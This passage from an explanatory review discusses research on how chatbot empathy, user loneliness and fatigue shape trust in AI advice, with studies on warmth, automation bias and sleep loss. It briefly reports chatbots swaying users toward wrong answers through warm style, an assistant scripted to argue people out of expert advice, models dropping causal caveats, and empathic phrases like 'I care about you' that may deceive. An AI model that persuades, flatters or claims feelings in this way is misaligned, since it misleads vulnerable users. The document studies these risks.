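The penalty for an AI label was smaller in newer work on relationship advice. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. In their second experiment, 500 participants rated the quality of the AI's advice at an average of 4.05 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for the human advice. They also rated the AI higher for detecting the friend's emotional state (4.17 compared with 3.50). Their ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions or situation did not differ reliably.

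An AI label lowered the quality rating from 3.91 to 3.60, a drop about half the size of the AI's actual advantage. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect. But the labels may have been easy to miss, because the researchers had to exclude almost a third of the people who started that experiment for not recalling who they were told had written the advice. Festor and colleagues also suggest that people may be getting used to friendly text from AI. None of their participants was facing a break-up as part of the study, and someone in real need might care more about who was writing.

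People still tend to choose a human over an AI when they can. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which participants chose a human or an AI before each reply and got a genuine reply from that source. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time but rated the AI's replies higher. In the most realistic study, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and received replies to one or two of them about eight hours later. The AI's replies scored 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making people feel heard.

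That advantage was about 0.8 points over replies by undergraduate assistants, but only about 0.2 over the carefully selected human replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected. All of the human replies in these experiments came from strangers, whereas the student at two in the morning would have been comparing the chatbot with her friend, who knows her.

### When an AI label helps

Chatbots also have an advantage in being machines, because people worry less about what a machine thinks of them. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) surveyed 199 American workers about what they generally expect of humans and of AI systems. On a seven-point scale, the workers rated the capacity for empathy at 6.41 for humans and 2.69 for AI, and the capacity for judging people negatively at 6.20 for humans and 3.76 for AI.

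In the first of six studies, 600 people imagined arriving late at a bookstore job after a traffic jam and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They wrote about it to what they believed was either a co-worker or an AI system, and then all heard the same supportive recording. Those who thought it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 out of 5, compared with 3.45) and less anxious (3.19, compared with 3.73). A second study, with 1,099 people, got similar results when the human was a stranger from a support hotline. The researchers collected this data in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but a third study in 2023 found the same pattern in live conversations about real incidents.

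Raveendhran and Foulk's participants felt better when they believed the support came from an AI, while Rubin's felt worse. This may be because they needed different things. Someone who has just been told off may mostly want to avoid being told off again, while someone who is grieving may want company in their grief. Raveendhran and Foulk studied minor upsets and measured feelings immediately afterwards, so their result may not extend to grief or to repeated conversations over time.

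Low expectations can also make a chatbot's reply impressive when the same reply from a friend would seem ordinary. In the later studies, people thought AI exceeded their expectations of its empathy more than human helpers did, and this made the support seem more effective. That advantage should fade as people come to expect warmth from chatbots.

### From "it understands me" to "it is right"

The experiments so far measured comfort and perceived empathy, not whether people then believe what the chatbot tells them. An accurate summary of the student's feelings is evidence that the chatbot has processed her account correctly. That is useful if she wants help working out what to write to her friend, but it isn't evidence about why the friend went quiet.

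People do not fully separate their judgements of a chatbot's warmth and competence. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how warm and how competent a chatbot seemed, each at three levels. Raising competence from the lowest level to the middle one increased the chatbot's perceived warmth by about 1.1 points, compared with 1.75 points for the same step in warmth itself. More competent replies also seemed more emotionally empathic. In the student's case, the effect would have to run the other way, with the chatbot's kindness making it seem more knowledgeable.

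A study of medical advice provides indirect evidence that perceived care and perceived competence move together. In 2024, Reis, Reis and Kunde gave 1,050 people advice that supposedly came from a human doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, they report that people rated the advice as less empathic (d = 0.27) and less reliable (d = 0.28) when they thought it came from an AI, but no harder to understand. Ratings fell just as much when they thought a doctor had used AI. People who sense less care may also expect less competence, but a general distrust of AI could instead have lowered both ratings without affecting clarity.

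A direct test requires changing the chatbot's manner and watching what people do. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot with either a warm or a neutral style suggested an answer to each, and half of its suggestions were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

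When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Some checked everything and some checked nothing, depending mainly on existing attitudes such as trust in chatbots. Yazan and colleagues think warmth makes people more likely to agree when they are uncertain. They also cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

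*Personalized to Persuade*, by the same three researchers, had a nearly opposite result. They told 407 people about Harborview, an invented city considering a system of flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. After deciding whether to approve this budget, participants talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts' recommendation. It was warm with some participants, using emojis and praise such as "Great question", and for some it explained its points through their job, studies or hobbies.

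The plain version, neither warm nor tailored, changed people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone weakened this effect. Together they restored it, but not beyond the plain version's level. In every group, most people who had first approved the budget then rejected it, and the groups did not detectably differ. People who trusted the assistant more were more likely to follow it, but neither warmth nor tailoring worked by raising trust.

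This counts against a simple rule that warm wording makes people comply, but it is weaker evidence about the student's situation. Praise and emojis are superficial forms of warmth, and someone reading about a flood budget has no hurt feelings for a reply to reflect. A mention of the reader's hobby may even look like a sales technique. The assistant also ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider the budget, and if that was enough to change most minds, warmth could have added little. The quiz also differed because its questions had right answers, and half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In Harborview, both sides offered only opinions, so following the assistant was not a mistake.

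The flood experiment also shows that trust and reliance can be only loosely connected. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but followed the assistant more. Measuring only trust would have placed them among the safer users.

Seeming human is different from seeming kind. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs of an AI adviser that combined a human or machine-like name, photo and writing style. Writing style mattered most. A version with human-like wording seemed more human than one with a human name and photo but machine-like wording (d = 0.41). But *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), which tested human-like design in several cultures, found no significant increase in either reported trust or trusting behavior. Its explanation is that people still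 judged whether the AI could help them and shared their goals. By that account, a human-like manner raises trust only if it changes one of those two beliefs. Language that fits users' feelings might do this by making the chatbot seem to share their goals.

How caring a chatbot feels is also a poor guide to how safe it is. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire its GPT-4o model, thousands of users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran three OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations and had another AI score the 2,100 replies. The models' empathy scores were almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-4o scored lowest at recognising a crisis (8.41, compared with 9.20 for GPT-5-mini) but higher at avoiding advice that should come from a professional (9.70, compared with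 9.28).

The users may still have noticed a real difference. Scores so close to the top of the scale leave little room to show one, and an AI judge may not measure what people meant by warmth. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller version of GPT-5, so its scores may not represent the newer models users had in mind. Still, users had no easy way to see the difference in crisis detection, which mattered more for their safety than tone did. Developers can also make the problem worse by training a model to be warm, which can reduce its accuracy.

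### Whether simulated empathy deceives people

Even when a chatbot's reply comforts someone, there is still an ethical question about whether a system that may feel nothing should write as if it cared. *Tool or Companion?* distinguishes sharing another person's emotion, understanding it, and being motivated to help. Critics argue that there is no shared emotion or motive behind a chatbot's empathic phrases, so they consider the empathy fake, and some consider it deceptive. The psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on the studies with Rubin, argues that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. For example, a friend who gives up sleep to listen shows how much you matter to them.

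Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues answer that it is more useful to ask whether the recipient feels comforted and cared for. As Wenger and colleagues summarise their case, AI doesn't tire of people's troubles, is available almost anywhere and is consistent. People also empathise more readily with loved ones than with strangers. Someone others find tedious or difficult might get more patience from a chatbot than from anyone they know.

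*Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a reply to Perry, objects to making the value of empathy depend on what the recipient thinks of the empathiser. It gives the example of a parent, whose empathy is valuable to a child whether or not the child regards it as genuine. The example shows that a recipient's doubts can't make empathy worthless. But it supports the case for chatbot empathy less than it might seem to, because the parent really does care and will act on that care later, and it is disputed whether a chatbot has anything comparable.

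Wenger's experiments partly support Perry's argument about effort. The more effort participants thought had gone into a reply, the more empathic they found it and the more heard they felt. But they thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Defenders can take this to mean that AI supplies what people value. Critics can see it as deception, because people are responding to a sign of sacrifice when there was none. Wenger and colleagues raise a third possibility, that participants found the question odd and answered as though the AI were a person.

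Users often know that they are talking to a chatbot. Garofalo and Vecchione (2025), in *All the Lonely People*, interviewed people who use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. Many first said they knew the chatbot wasn't real, then described relief at being able to speak without fear of being judged or burdening anyone. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 47-year-old man reported that he had "felt cared for and listened to" although he wasn't talking to a human. A 20-year-old who had lost his father opened up more because ChatGPT seemed like someone who genuinely cared, even though he sensed that no real human was behind the messages.

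The charge of deception is stronger against some sentences than others. "That sounds really hurtful" can be true no matter who or what says it, but "I care about you" is false if the system cares about nothing. A user who knows this may still respond to the words. The student could know exactly what a chatbot is, take comfort from its reply, and still mistakenly treat its kindness as a reason to believe its guess.

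## What loneliness changes

The student was lonely when she read the chatbot's reply, and she might have taken it more lightly if a flatmate had still been awake to talk to. Loneliness could make people turn to chatbots more often, see them as more human, trust them more or come to depend on them, and any one of these could happen without the others.

### Turning to a chatbot

When Garofalo and Vecchione asked people when during the day they used chatbots for support, the usual answer was "When I'm alone." People mentioned bouts of insomnia and the gaps after a work meeting or before a date. Some, though, used the chatbot as a refuge from too much stimulation rather than for company.

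In one survey, lonelier people used companion chatbots little more than others did, though they should use them more if loneliness drives people to chatbots. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), of the MIT Media Lab, surveyed 404 adults for *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*. All had used a companion chatbot every week for at least a month, most often Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. Loneliness had no significant correlation with how often people used the chatbot (0.05) and only a small one with how long each session lasted (0.10). Squaring the second correlation shows that loneliness and session length shared about 1% of their variation.

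In a survey of regular companion chatbot users, only 12% had first tried one for companionship. More had been curious about the technology (31%) or wanted entertainment (26%). But the lonelier groups were more likely to want companionship or emotional support, so loneliness seems to affect what people want from a chatbot more than how much they use it. Loneliness may also affect who starts using one, but the survey couldn't show this because it included only regular users.

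### Seeing a chatbot as human

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. In *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction*, Epley, Akalis and colleagues (2008) proposed that people who lack human company anthropomorphise to try to make up for it. In the first of three studies, chronically lonely people were more inclined to humanise gadgets, such as an alarm clock that moves away so that the sleeper has to get up to turn it off. In the other two studies, on supernatural beings and pets, the researchers made some participants feel lonely and again found support for their idea. The third study also suggested that a bad mood alone doesn't have this effect.

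Other researchers found similar results. *Loneliness affects judgments about whether faces are real or artificial* (International Society for Presence Research, 2014) describes an experiment in which people were told that their questionnaire answers predicted either a solitary future or lasting friendships. Those who expected to be alone judged more of the blended faces they saw to be alive. In *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, the psychologist Jennifer Bartz and colleagues reproduced the link between loneliness and humanising gadgets in a study of 178 people. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them humanise gadgets less. Attachment anxiety (a preoccupation with closeness and a fear of abandonment) predicted humanising better than loneliness did.

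The largest test of whether lonelier people anthropomorphize more found weak to no support for the link. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated the questionnaire part of the original research with 885 Americans, after reviewers had approved their plan. A sample of that size is usually enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.1. Chambers (2024), in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*, calls the result a failure to replicate and adds that later experiments that tried to make people feel lonely have had mixed results.

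A reviewer of the new study worried about how low the anthropomorphism scores were. If hardly anyone thinks an alarm clock has intentions, loneliness can make little difference to the scores. The researchers used the original gadgets, which critics could call dated, but critics could have said that a study with newer gadgets wasn't a replication. Participants humanised gadgets less when they felt able to control them, and a chatbot's replies are harder to control than an alarm clock.

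Research on robots is also inconsistent. *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts* (2023) cites one study in which loneliness made people more inclined to humanise robots and another in which it made them less so. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three studies in China in which people humanised robots more when they felt more connected to others.

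A few studies involve machines that people talk to. *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* reports an eight-week pilot in which people aged 75 or over who lived alone received a voice assistant. Their loneliness at the start was the main predictor of whether they greeted the device with friendly phrases. They may have thought of it as a person, or they may only have missed having someone to say good morning to. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 adults in China who used AI companions. Lonelier people tended to see their companion as more human, but the correlation was only 0.19. A chatbot that answers in fluent sentences probably seems fairly human to most of its users, lonely or not.

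### Trusting a chatbot

Lonely people say they trust others less. Stepanova, Alt and Hopfensitz (2025), in *Loneliness and Trust*, surveyed 27,296 people across the European Union, of whom 13% had felt lonely most or all of the time in the previous four weeks. On a ten-point scale of trust in most people, the lonely averaged 5.21 and everyone else 6.03. Earlier studies they review suggest that loneliness reduces trust and that low trust also increases loneliness. In Dutch data from 2008 to 2020, people's trust fell as their loneliness rose, while among 278 British pupils and students, those who trusted others less tended to be lonelier later.

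Stepanova and colleagues also had participants play a trust game. One player receives five coins and decides how many to send to an anonymous partner. The researchers triple the coins sent, and the partner decides how many to return. Sending coins means trusting a stranger, with a chance of real money at stake. Lonely players sent slightly more than others, 2.61 coins compared with 2.49. They didn't expect more back, so the researchers conclude that lonely players were more willing to take a social risk.

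*Loneliness and the Social Brain* (Lieberz, Shamay‐Tsoory and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study, found more caution among lonely people. It screened 3,678 adults and compared 42 who were very lonely with 40 who were not lonely. The lonely group reported much less trust in others (d = 1.02) and preferred to stand further from a stranger. A pleasant conversation with that stranger improved the mood of the group that wasn't lonely, but didn't reliably improve the mood of the lonely group. The lonely group also invested less money in a trust game, though the difference was barely statistically significant. They were about as cautious in a comparable game of risk, so they may have been avoiding losses in general.

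Distrust may show more clearly when people deal with the same partner repeatedly. In *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia*, Bellucci, Keramati and colleagues (2025) had 54 people, 29 of whom had a psychotic disorder, play up to 20 rounds with each of three partners. The participants believed the partners were human, but a computer program generated the partners' responses. Lonelier participants trusted even generous partners less, and they reacted more strongly when a partner became less generous.

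Bellucci and colleagues used a mathematical model to separate what people expected from how far they acted on it. In simplified form, the value of sending money is

u = e − (1 − τ)s + 3τsr,

where e is the money a player starts with, s is the amount sent and r is the share of the tripled sum that the player expects back. The last quantity, τ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures the player's willingness to rely on that expectation. Suppose two people each have £10, are thinking of sending £5, and expect half of the resulting £15 back. If τ is 0.5, sending has a value of 10 − 2.5 + 3.75 = 11.25, which is better than keeping the £10. If τ is 0.3, the value is 10 − 3.5 + 2.25 = 8.75, so that person keeps the money despite expecting the same return. Lonelier people had a lower τ. They could expect a partner to be generous and still hold back.

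Lonely people may feel much less of this caution with a chatbot, because confiding in it carries little risk. If the student rings her friend, she may hear that the friendship is over. The chatbot answers within seconds at any hour and won't reject her. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* links lonely people's distrust to face-to-face contact, especially where rejection is possible. Admitting to loneliness can also feel shameful, and Garofalo and Vecchione describe the chatbot as a confidant that never "flees, flinches, or turns away". In experiments by Raveendhran and Foulk, people were less afraid of being judged when they thought they were talking to an AI.

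Confiding in a chatbot is different from believing it, but beliefs about motives might connect the two. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes cite an earlier experiment in which people rated an AI's trustworthiness differently depending on what the researchers had led them to believe about its motives. If lonely people distrust other people's motives but think a chatbot has none, they might accept its advice more readily. This is an inference from several separate findings.

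The limited direct evidence is less favourable to it. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that lonely people may trust AI less, which would fit a general distrust that extends to machines. The effects of loneliness might also depend on how long it lasts. *How do consumers perceive virtual agents with behavioral realism?* predicts that people who feel lonely at the moment will be more willing to use an agent that replies naturally, while people who are lonely by disposition will prefer one with scripted replies. But willingness to use an agent is a poor guide to whether someone would believe it.

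Measuring the weight of advice, or how far people shift their answers towards advice they receive, would be more informative. Researchers could give lonely and less lonely people the same advice, some of it wrong, and attribute it to either a chatbot or a person. If lonely people moved further than others towards the chatbot's wrong answers, but no further towards a person's, that would be good evidence that their usual distrust doesn't extend to chatbots. If they moved further towards both, loneliness might make people less sure of their own judgement.

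### Depending on a chatbot

In the MIT survey, loneliness and problematic use often occurred together, but many users had only one of them. Problematic use includes losing control over one's use and feeling bad when the chatbot is unavailable. The researchers statistically sorted participants into seven profiles. The table shows each profile's averages in standard deviations from the whole sample's average, so 0 is average and positive numbers are above average.

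| Profile | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lonely light users | 15% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
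| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The fulfilled dependent users had the longest sessions and the highest problematic use, yet they were slightly less lonely than average and reported that the chatbot had improved their dealings with people. The lonely moderate users had similarly high problematic use but shorter sessions, and tended to prefer chatbots to humans. The lonely light users were almost as lonely but had only average problematic use.

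The boundaries between these profiles are blurry. The silhouette score, a common measure of how well groups separate, runs from −1 to 1, and here it was −0.04. This means that people were, on average, slightly closer to a neighbouring group than to their own. The profiles are useful for describing patterns, but many users would not fit neatly into one.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes also built a model to explain why some users were lonelier than others. It accounted for about half of the variance in loneliness, mostly through factors other than the amount of chatbot use. A person one standard deviation higher in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel negative emotions, was 0.36 standard deviations lonelier, with the other factors held constant. Users with larger social networks (−0.32) and more agreeable users (−0.15) were less lonely, while users with more problematic use were lonelier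 (0.17). Session length did not directly predict loneliness (0.06, not statistically significant). Users with longer sessions had more problematic use, but this indirect link to loneliness was tiny (0.02). The model cannot show whether loneliness makes people lose control over their use or losing control makes them lonelier.

The Chinese survey of 666 users measured something closer to emotional reliance, using statements about needing the companion for emotional stability and sometimes putting it before real people. Lonelier users scored a little higher (correlation 0.19). Once Liu, Shih and colleagues accounted for how human the companion seemed and how well it met users' psychological needs, such as feeling accepted and free to express themselves, loneliness had no direct association with their scores (0.016).

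The link between how well a companion chatbot satisfied users' needs and how much they depended on it seemed stronger among lonelier users. For them, a one-standard-deviation increase in need satisfaction went with an increase of 0.41 standard deviations in dependence, compared with 0.23 for less lonely users. This may be because people with close friends can enjoy feeling accepted by a chatbot without needing it, while people without close friends have nowhere else to get that feeling.

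The result is fragile, however. The effect of loneliness was smaller and no longer statistically significant among the 583 people who mainly used one of the five named companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. It was much stronger among the 83 who mainly used another product. Attachment anxiety had almost the same effect as loneliness, so the pattern may reflect insecurity about relationships more generally. Liu, Shih and colleagues consider this finding less robust than the overall links between human-likeness, satisfaction and dependence.

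### Whether loneliness is the cause

Most of these studies measured how lonely people already were, and lonely people differ from others in many ways. In the European survey, 18% of people aged 16 to 25 were lonely, compared with 6% of those over 65. Pew found that young adults are also about twice as likely as adults in general to use chatbots for emotional support. Researchers who didn't account for age could therefore find that lonely people use chatbots more for support even if loneliness had no effect. Lonely people also differ in mood. About half of the lonely Europeans had often felt depressed in the past week, compared with 14% of the whole sample.

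Personality can have the same effect. *Loneliness and the Big Five Personality Traits*, which combined results from 93,668 people, found that loneliness correlated 0.36 with neuroticism and −0.37 with extraversion. Suppose neuroticism also correlated 0.5 (an invented figure) with dependence on chatbots. Loneliness and dependence would then correlate at 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, almost exactly the figure in the Chinese survey, even if loneliness contributed nothing. Researchers can adjust only for traits they have measured, as the MIT model did for neuroticism.

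Experiments that make randomly chosen people feel lonely avoid this problem, because the groups should have similar personalities to begin with. But hearing a gloomy prediction about one's future friendships is much briefer than spending years without close friends. If people look for company when they are briefly lonely but learn to avoid it when loneliness lasts, the results may apply better to someone like the student, on one bad night, than to people who have been lonely for years.

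## What fatigue changes

The student was also awake at two in the morning. Losing sleep or doing long mental work might make people rely more on advice, check it less, or avoid other people. Any of these could give a chatbot more influence. Most of the experiments involved human advisers or no adviser at all, so applying their results to chatbots is largely an inference.

### Taking advice after a night without sleep

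*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016) reports the most relevant experiment, in which 96 undergraduates estimated flight distances between European cities. Of these, 46 had stayed awake all night in the laboratory without caffeine, and 50 had slept normally. For each of 30 pairs of cities, participants gave a first estimate, saw an adviser's and then gave a final one. The researchers told them that the two advisers had done the task earlier and ranked 7th and 52nd out of 100 for accuracy. The higher-ranked adviser's estimates were off by 16% on average and the lower-ranked adviser's by 55%.

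The researchers then calculated the weight of advice, |final − first| / |advice − first|. Someone who first guesses 400 km for Paris to Amsterdam, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km has a weight of 0.5. This measures how much the advice changed the estimate, not whether it made the estimate more accurate. The true distance is 429 km, so the error falls from 29 km to 21 km. Adopting the advice completely would have raised it to 71 km.

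On average, the sleepless participants moved 43% of the way towards the advice, while the rested ones moved 34%. The table shows the results for each adviser.

| Adviser | Weight of advice, rested | Weight of advice, sleepless | Fall in error, rested (percentage points) | Fall in error, sleepless (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre (ranked 52nd) | 0.22 | 0.34 | 8 | 5 |
| Good (ranked 7th) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 20 | 27 |

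Lost sleep clearly increased the weight people gave to the mediocre adviser (d = 0.78). The increase for the good adviser was smaller and not statistically significant (d = 0.32), but the sleepless group still gained more accuracy from the good adviser than the rested group did. Their first estimates were slightly worse overall, but with the good adviser's help their average error was 23%, compared with 24% for the rested group. They got no such benefit from relying more on the mediocre adviser.

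Listening to the mediocre adviser may still have been reasonable. The sleepless participants' own first estimates were off by 52%, hardly better than the adviser's. When two guesses are about equally good and their errors are unrelated, averaging them usually improves accuracy, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Both groups gave the mediocre adviser less weight than that. People generally give too little weight to advice, and fatigue may partly offset that habit.

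Häusser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the overall effect. Tired people may be less confident and use advice to compensate, or they may have less self-control and be easier to influence. The experiment measured neither confidence nor self-control. Participants knew each adviser's rank and saw whose advice they were getting every time, so the effect is unlikely to come from tired people being unable to tell good advisers from bad ones. Chatbot users don't have a ranking, so tired users might also have that difficulty.

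It also matters whether tired people know that they are impaired. Häusser and colleagues cite studies in which people's confidence fell along with their performance. *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence* (Krizan and Curran, 2024), a review of research relevant to police interviews, cites studies in which people's sense of their own sleepiness didn't fully match how badly they were doing. People who know they are too tired to think clearly have a good reason to ask for help and to put off a big decision until morning, but people who don't know may do neither.

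So a tired person might do well to rely more on a chatbot for factual questions that it usually gets right. But when the student asked about her friend's motives, the chatbot was at best like the mediocre adviser, and nobody had told her how good an adviser it was.

### Judging by appearance

Fatigue might also make people judge a text by how it looks or reads, since checking its content takes effort. Engle-Friedman, Mathew and colleagues (2018), in *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, compared 20 students who had stayed awake all night with 19 who had slept at home. All of them saw pictures of two refrigerators, an attractive one with a bad customer review and an ugly one with a good review. The sleepless students rated the ugly refrigerator's quality at 3.37 out of 5, compared with 4.21 for the others, so they seem to have relied more on the picture and less on the review. But they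 were not misled by the attractive refrigerator's looks, since students in both groups typically gave it the lowest possible rating.

If fluent prose works like an attractive picture, this result suggests that lost sleep might put people off good information that is hard to read, and that it would not make a smooth but obviously bad answer convincing. The sleepless students also expected a 35-page article to take 129 minutes to read, compared with 77 minutes for the others. A tired person with a medical question might therefore give up on a dense leaflet and be left with only the chatbot's answer.

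In another task, 90% of the sleepless students skipped the instructions, compared with 58% of the others. This made more work for them, because the instructions were to answer only one of the four questions. The groups did not differ on other measures, such as how often they chose easier maths problems or how hard they expected a jigsaw puzzle to be. With only 39 participants and so many comparisons, some of the differences could be due to chance. But the students who slept at home averaged only 5.9 hours, so a properly rested group might have differed more.

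### Accepting suggestions

Lost sleep can also make people more likely to repeat false details they have read. Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*, showed 58 young adults photographs of two crimes. Forty minutes later, the participants read accounts that contradicted the photographs on 24 points, then answered questions about what the photographs had shown. Those who had been awake all night gave answers from the misleading accounts more often than those who had slept normally (d = 0.99).

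Milder sleep loss had a smaller effect. Among young adults who spent five hours a night in bed for a week, the increase was about half as large (d = 0.53) and not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 54 teenagers, the same amount of sleep loss had a similar effect (d = 0.58), which was only just statistically significant.

The participants did not necessarily remember seeing the false details. When Lo and colleagues counted only the false answers that people also believed came from the photographs, lost sleep made no significant difference in either experiment. A chatbot could still influence a tired user in this way when it retells her story. If it describes three unanswered messages as "being ignored", she might use that phrase the next day when telling someone else what happened.

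Tired people may also give in more easily to pressure to agree. In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues asked students to sign a statement falsely admitting to doing something wrong a week earlier. Half of the sleep-deprived students signed, compared with 18% of the rested ones, according to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Sleep deprivation one reason people give false confessions*. After further urging, the figures rose to 68% and 39%.

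Krizan and Curran think exhausted suspects may confess partly to make the questioning stop. A chatbot user can stop at any time, so this probably applies less to chatbots than the result on misleading accounts does. There may be a weaker parallel when someone is too worried to sleep and accepts the chatbot's answer, even an unwelcome one, to settle the question for the night.

Nobody has established how tired people must be before these effects appear. If the student got up at eight, she had been awake for 18 hours, six fewer than Häusser's participants. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2014. Sixteen found that people made worse decisions after losing sleep, and six found no significant effect. In one study, people who lost an hour of sleep a night for several nights did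 as well as rested people on a gambling task. But two others found that several short nights impaired decisions more than one night without sleep. Someone who regularly stays up late talking to a chatbot may therefore be more affected than a single late night would suggest.

### Keeping away from people

Tired people may also be less inclined to seek out company. In *Sleep loss causes social withdrawal and loneliness*, Ben Simon and Walker (2018) tested 18 young adults after a normal night and after a night without sleep. Participants kept about 13% more distance from someone walking towards them when they had not slept. After the sleepless night, brain regions that track how close others are also responded more strongly to approaching people, while regions involved in understanding others' intentions responded less strongly.

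In an online survey of 138 people over two nights, those who slept worse on the second night tended to feel lonelier the next day, but the correlation was weak (magnitude 0.20). When 1,033 strangers watched short interviews with the laboratory participants, they rated those filmed after a sleepless night as lonelier and were less keen to work with them.

A tired person who avoids people might find a chatbot appealing because it offers support without company. They might equally not want to talk at all, even to a chatbot. Ben Simon and Walker did not ask whether participants still wanted company while keeping their distance.

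Findings from daily life are less consistent. *The new science of sleep*, a 2024 review, links poor sleep to loneliness and to less desire to interact with others. But in *Examining bi-directional links between loneliness, social connectedness and sleep*, longer sleep predicted feeling less safe with others. More restful sleep predicted fewer positive social interactions, but also more time with family and friends. If poor sleep does make people lonelier, a survey could find that tired people use chatbots more for comfort, even though loneliness is the more direct reason.

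### Mental load and unchecked advice

People often accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, even when they have evidence against it. Researchers call this automation bias and first described it in aviation. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, reports that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found people especially likely to skip checks when under mental load. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* adds complex tasks and time pressure as risk factors.

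Mental load means having a lot to deal with at the moment, while fatigue can last after the work is over. Both plausibly leave people with less attention for checking, but a finding about busy pilots or doctors may not apply to a tired person lying in bed with a phone and nothing else to do.

Automation bias can be strong even in experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment did not compare tired radiologists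 with rested ones, so it can't show how much fatigue would add to the bias.

Doctors can make the same mistake with the language models behind chatbots. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians followed a model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong. It is less clear whether fluent text makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

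Chatbots may also leave out warnings that would prompt a user to check. Okumura gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google business scenarios in which two things occurred together but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. The models pointed this out at least 92% of the time in response to academic questions, but no more than 18% of the time in response to requests for practical advice. Asking a model to reconsider whether the relationship was causal restored the warning in at least 71% of cases. That follow-up is easy to ask, but a tired user may be less likely to think of it.

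### The trouble with "ego depletion"

When 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people to see whether using self-control on one task leaves less for the next, they did not find the effect. They were testing ego depletion, a theory psychologists introduced in 1998, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource. The theory resembles the common belief that a demanding day uses up a person's willpower and leaves them easier to persuade. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, recall that their own earlier analysis of published studies had found a medium-sized effect (d = 0.62). Another team then found that small studies had inflated the average, and its corrected estimate was close to zero.

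In a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Dang (2016) objected that the replication's tiring task was too weak. In the original version, people first got used to crossing out every "e" in a text, then had to resist the habit when the rules became more complicated. The replication left out the first stage, so participants had no habit to resist.

Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried again with 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Twenty laboratories used a version of the letter task that restored the first stage, and 16 had people write a story under awkward restrictions. The effect was tiny and not statistically significant (d = 0.06). The data were four times as likely under no effect as under a modest effect of around 0.30.

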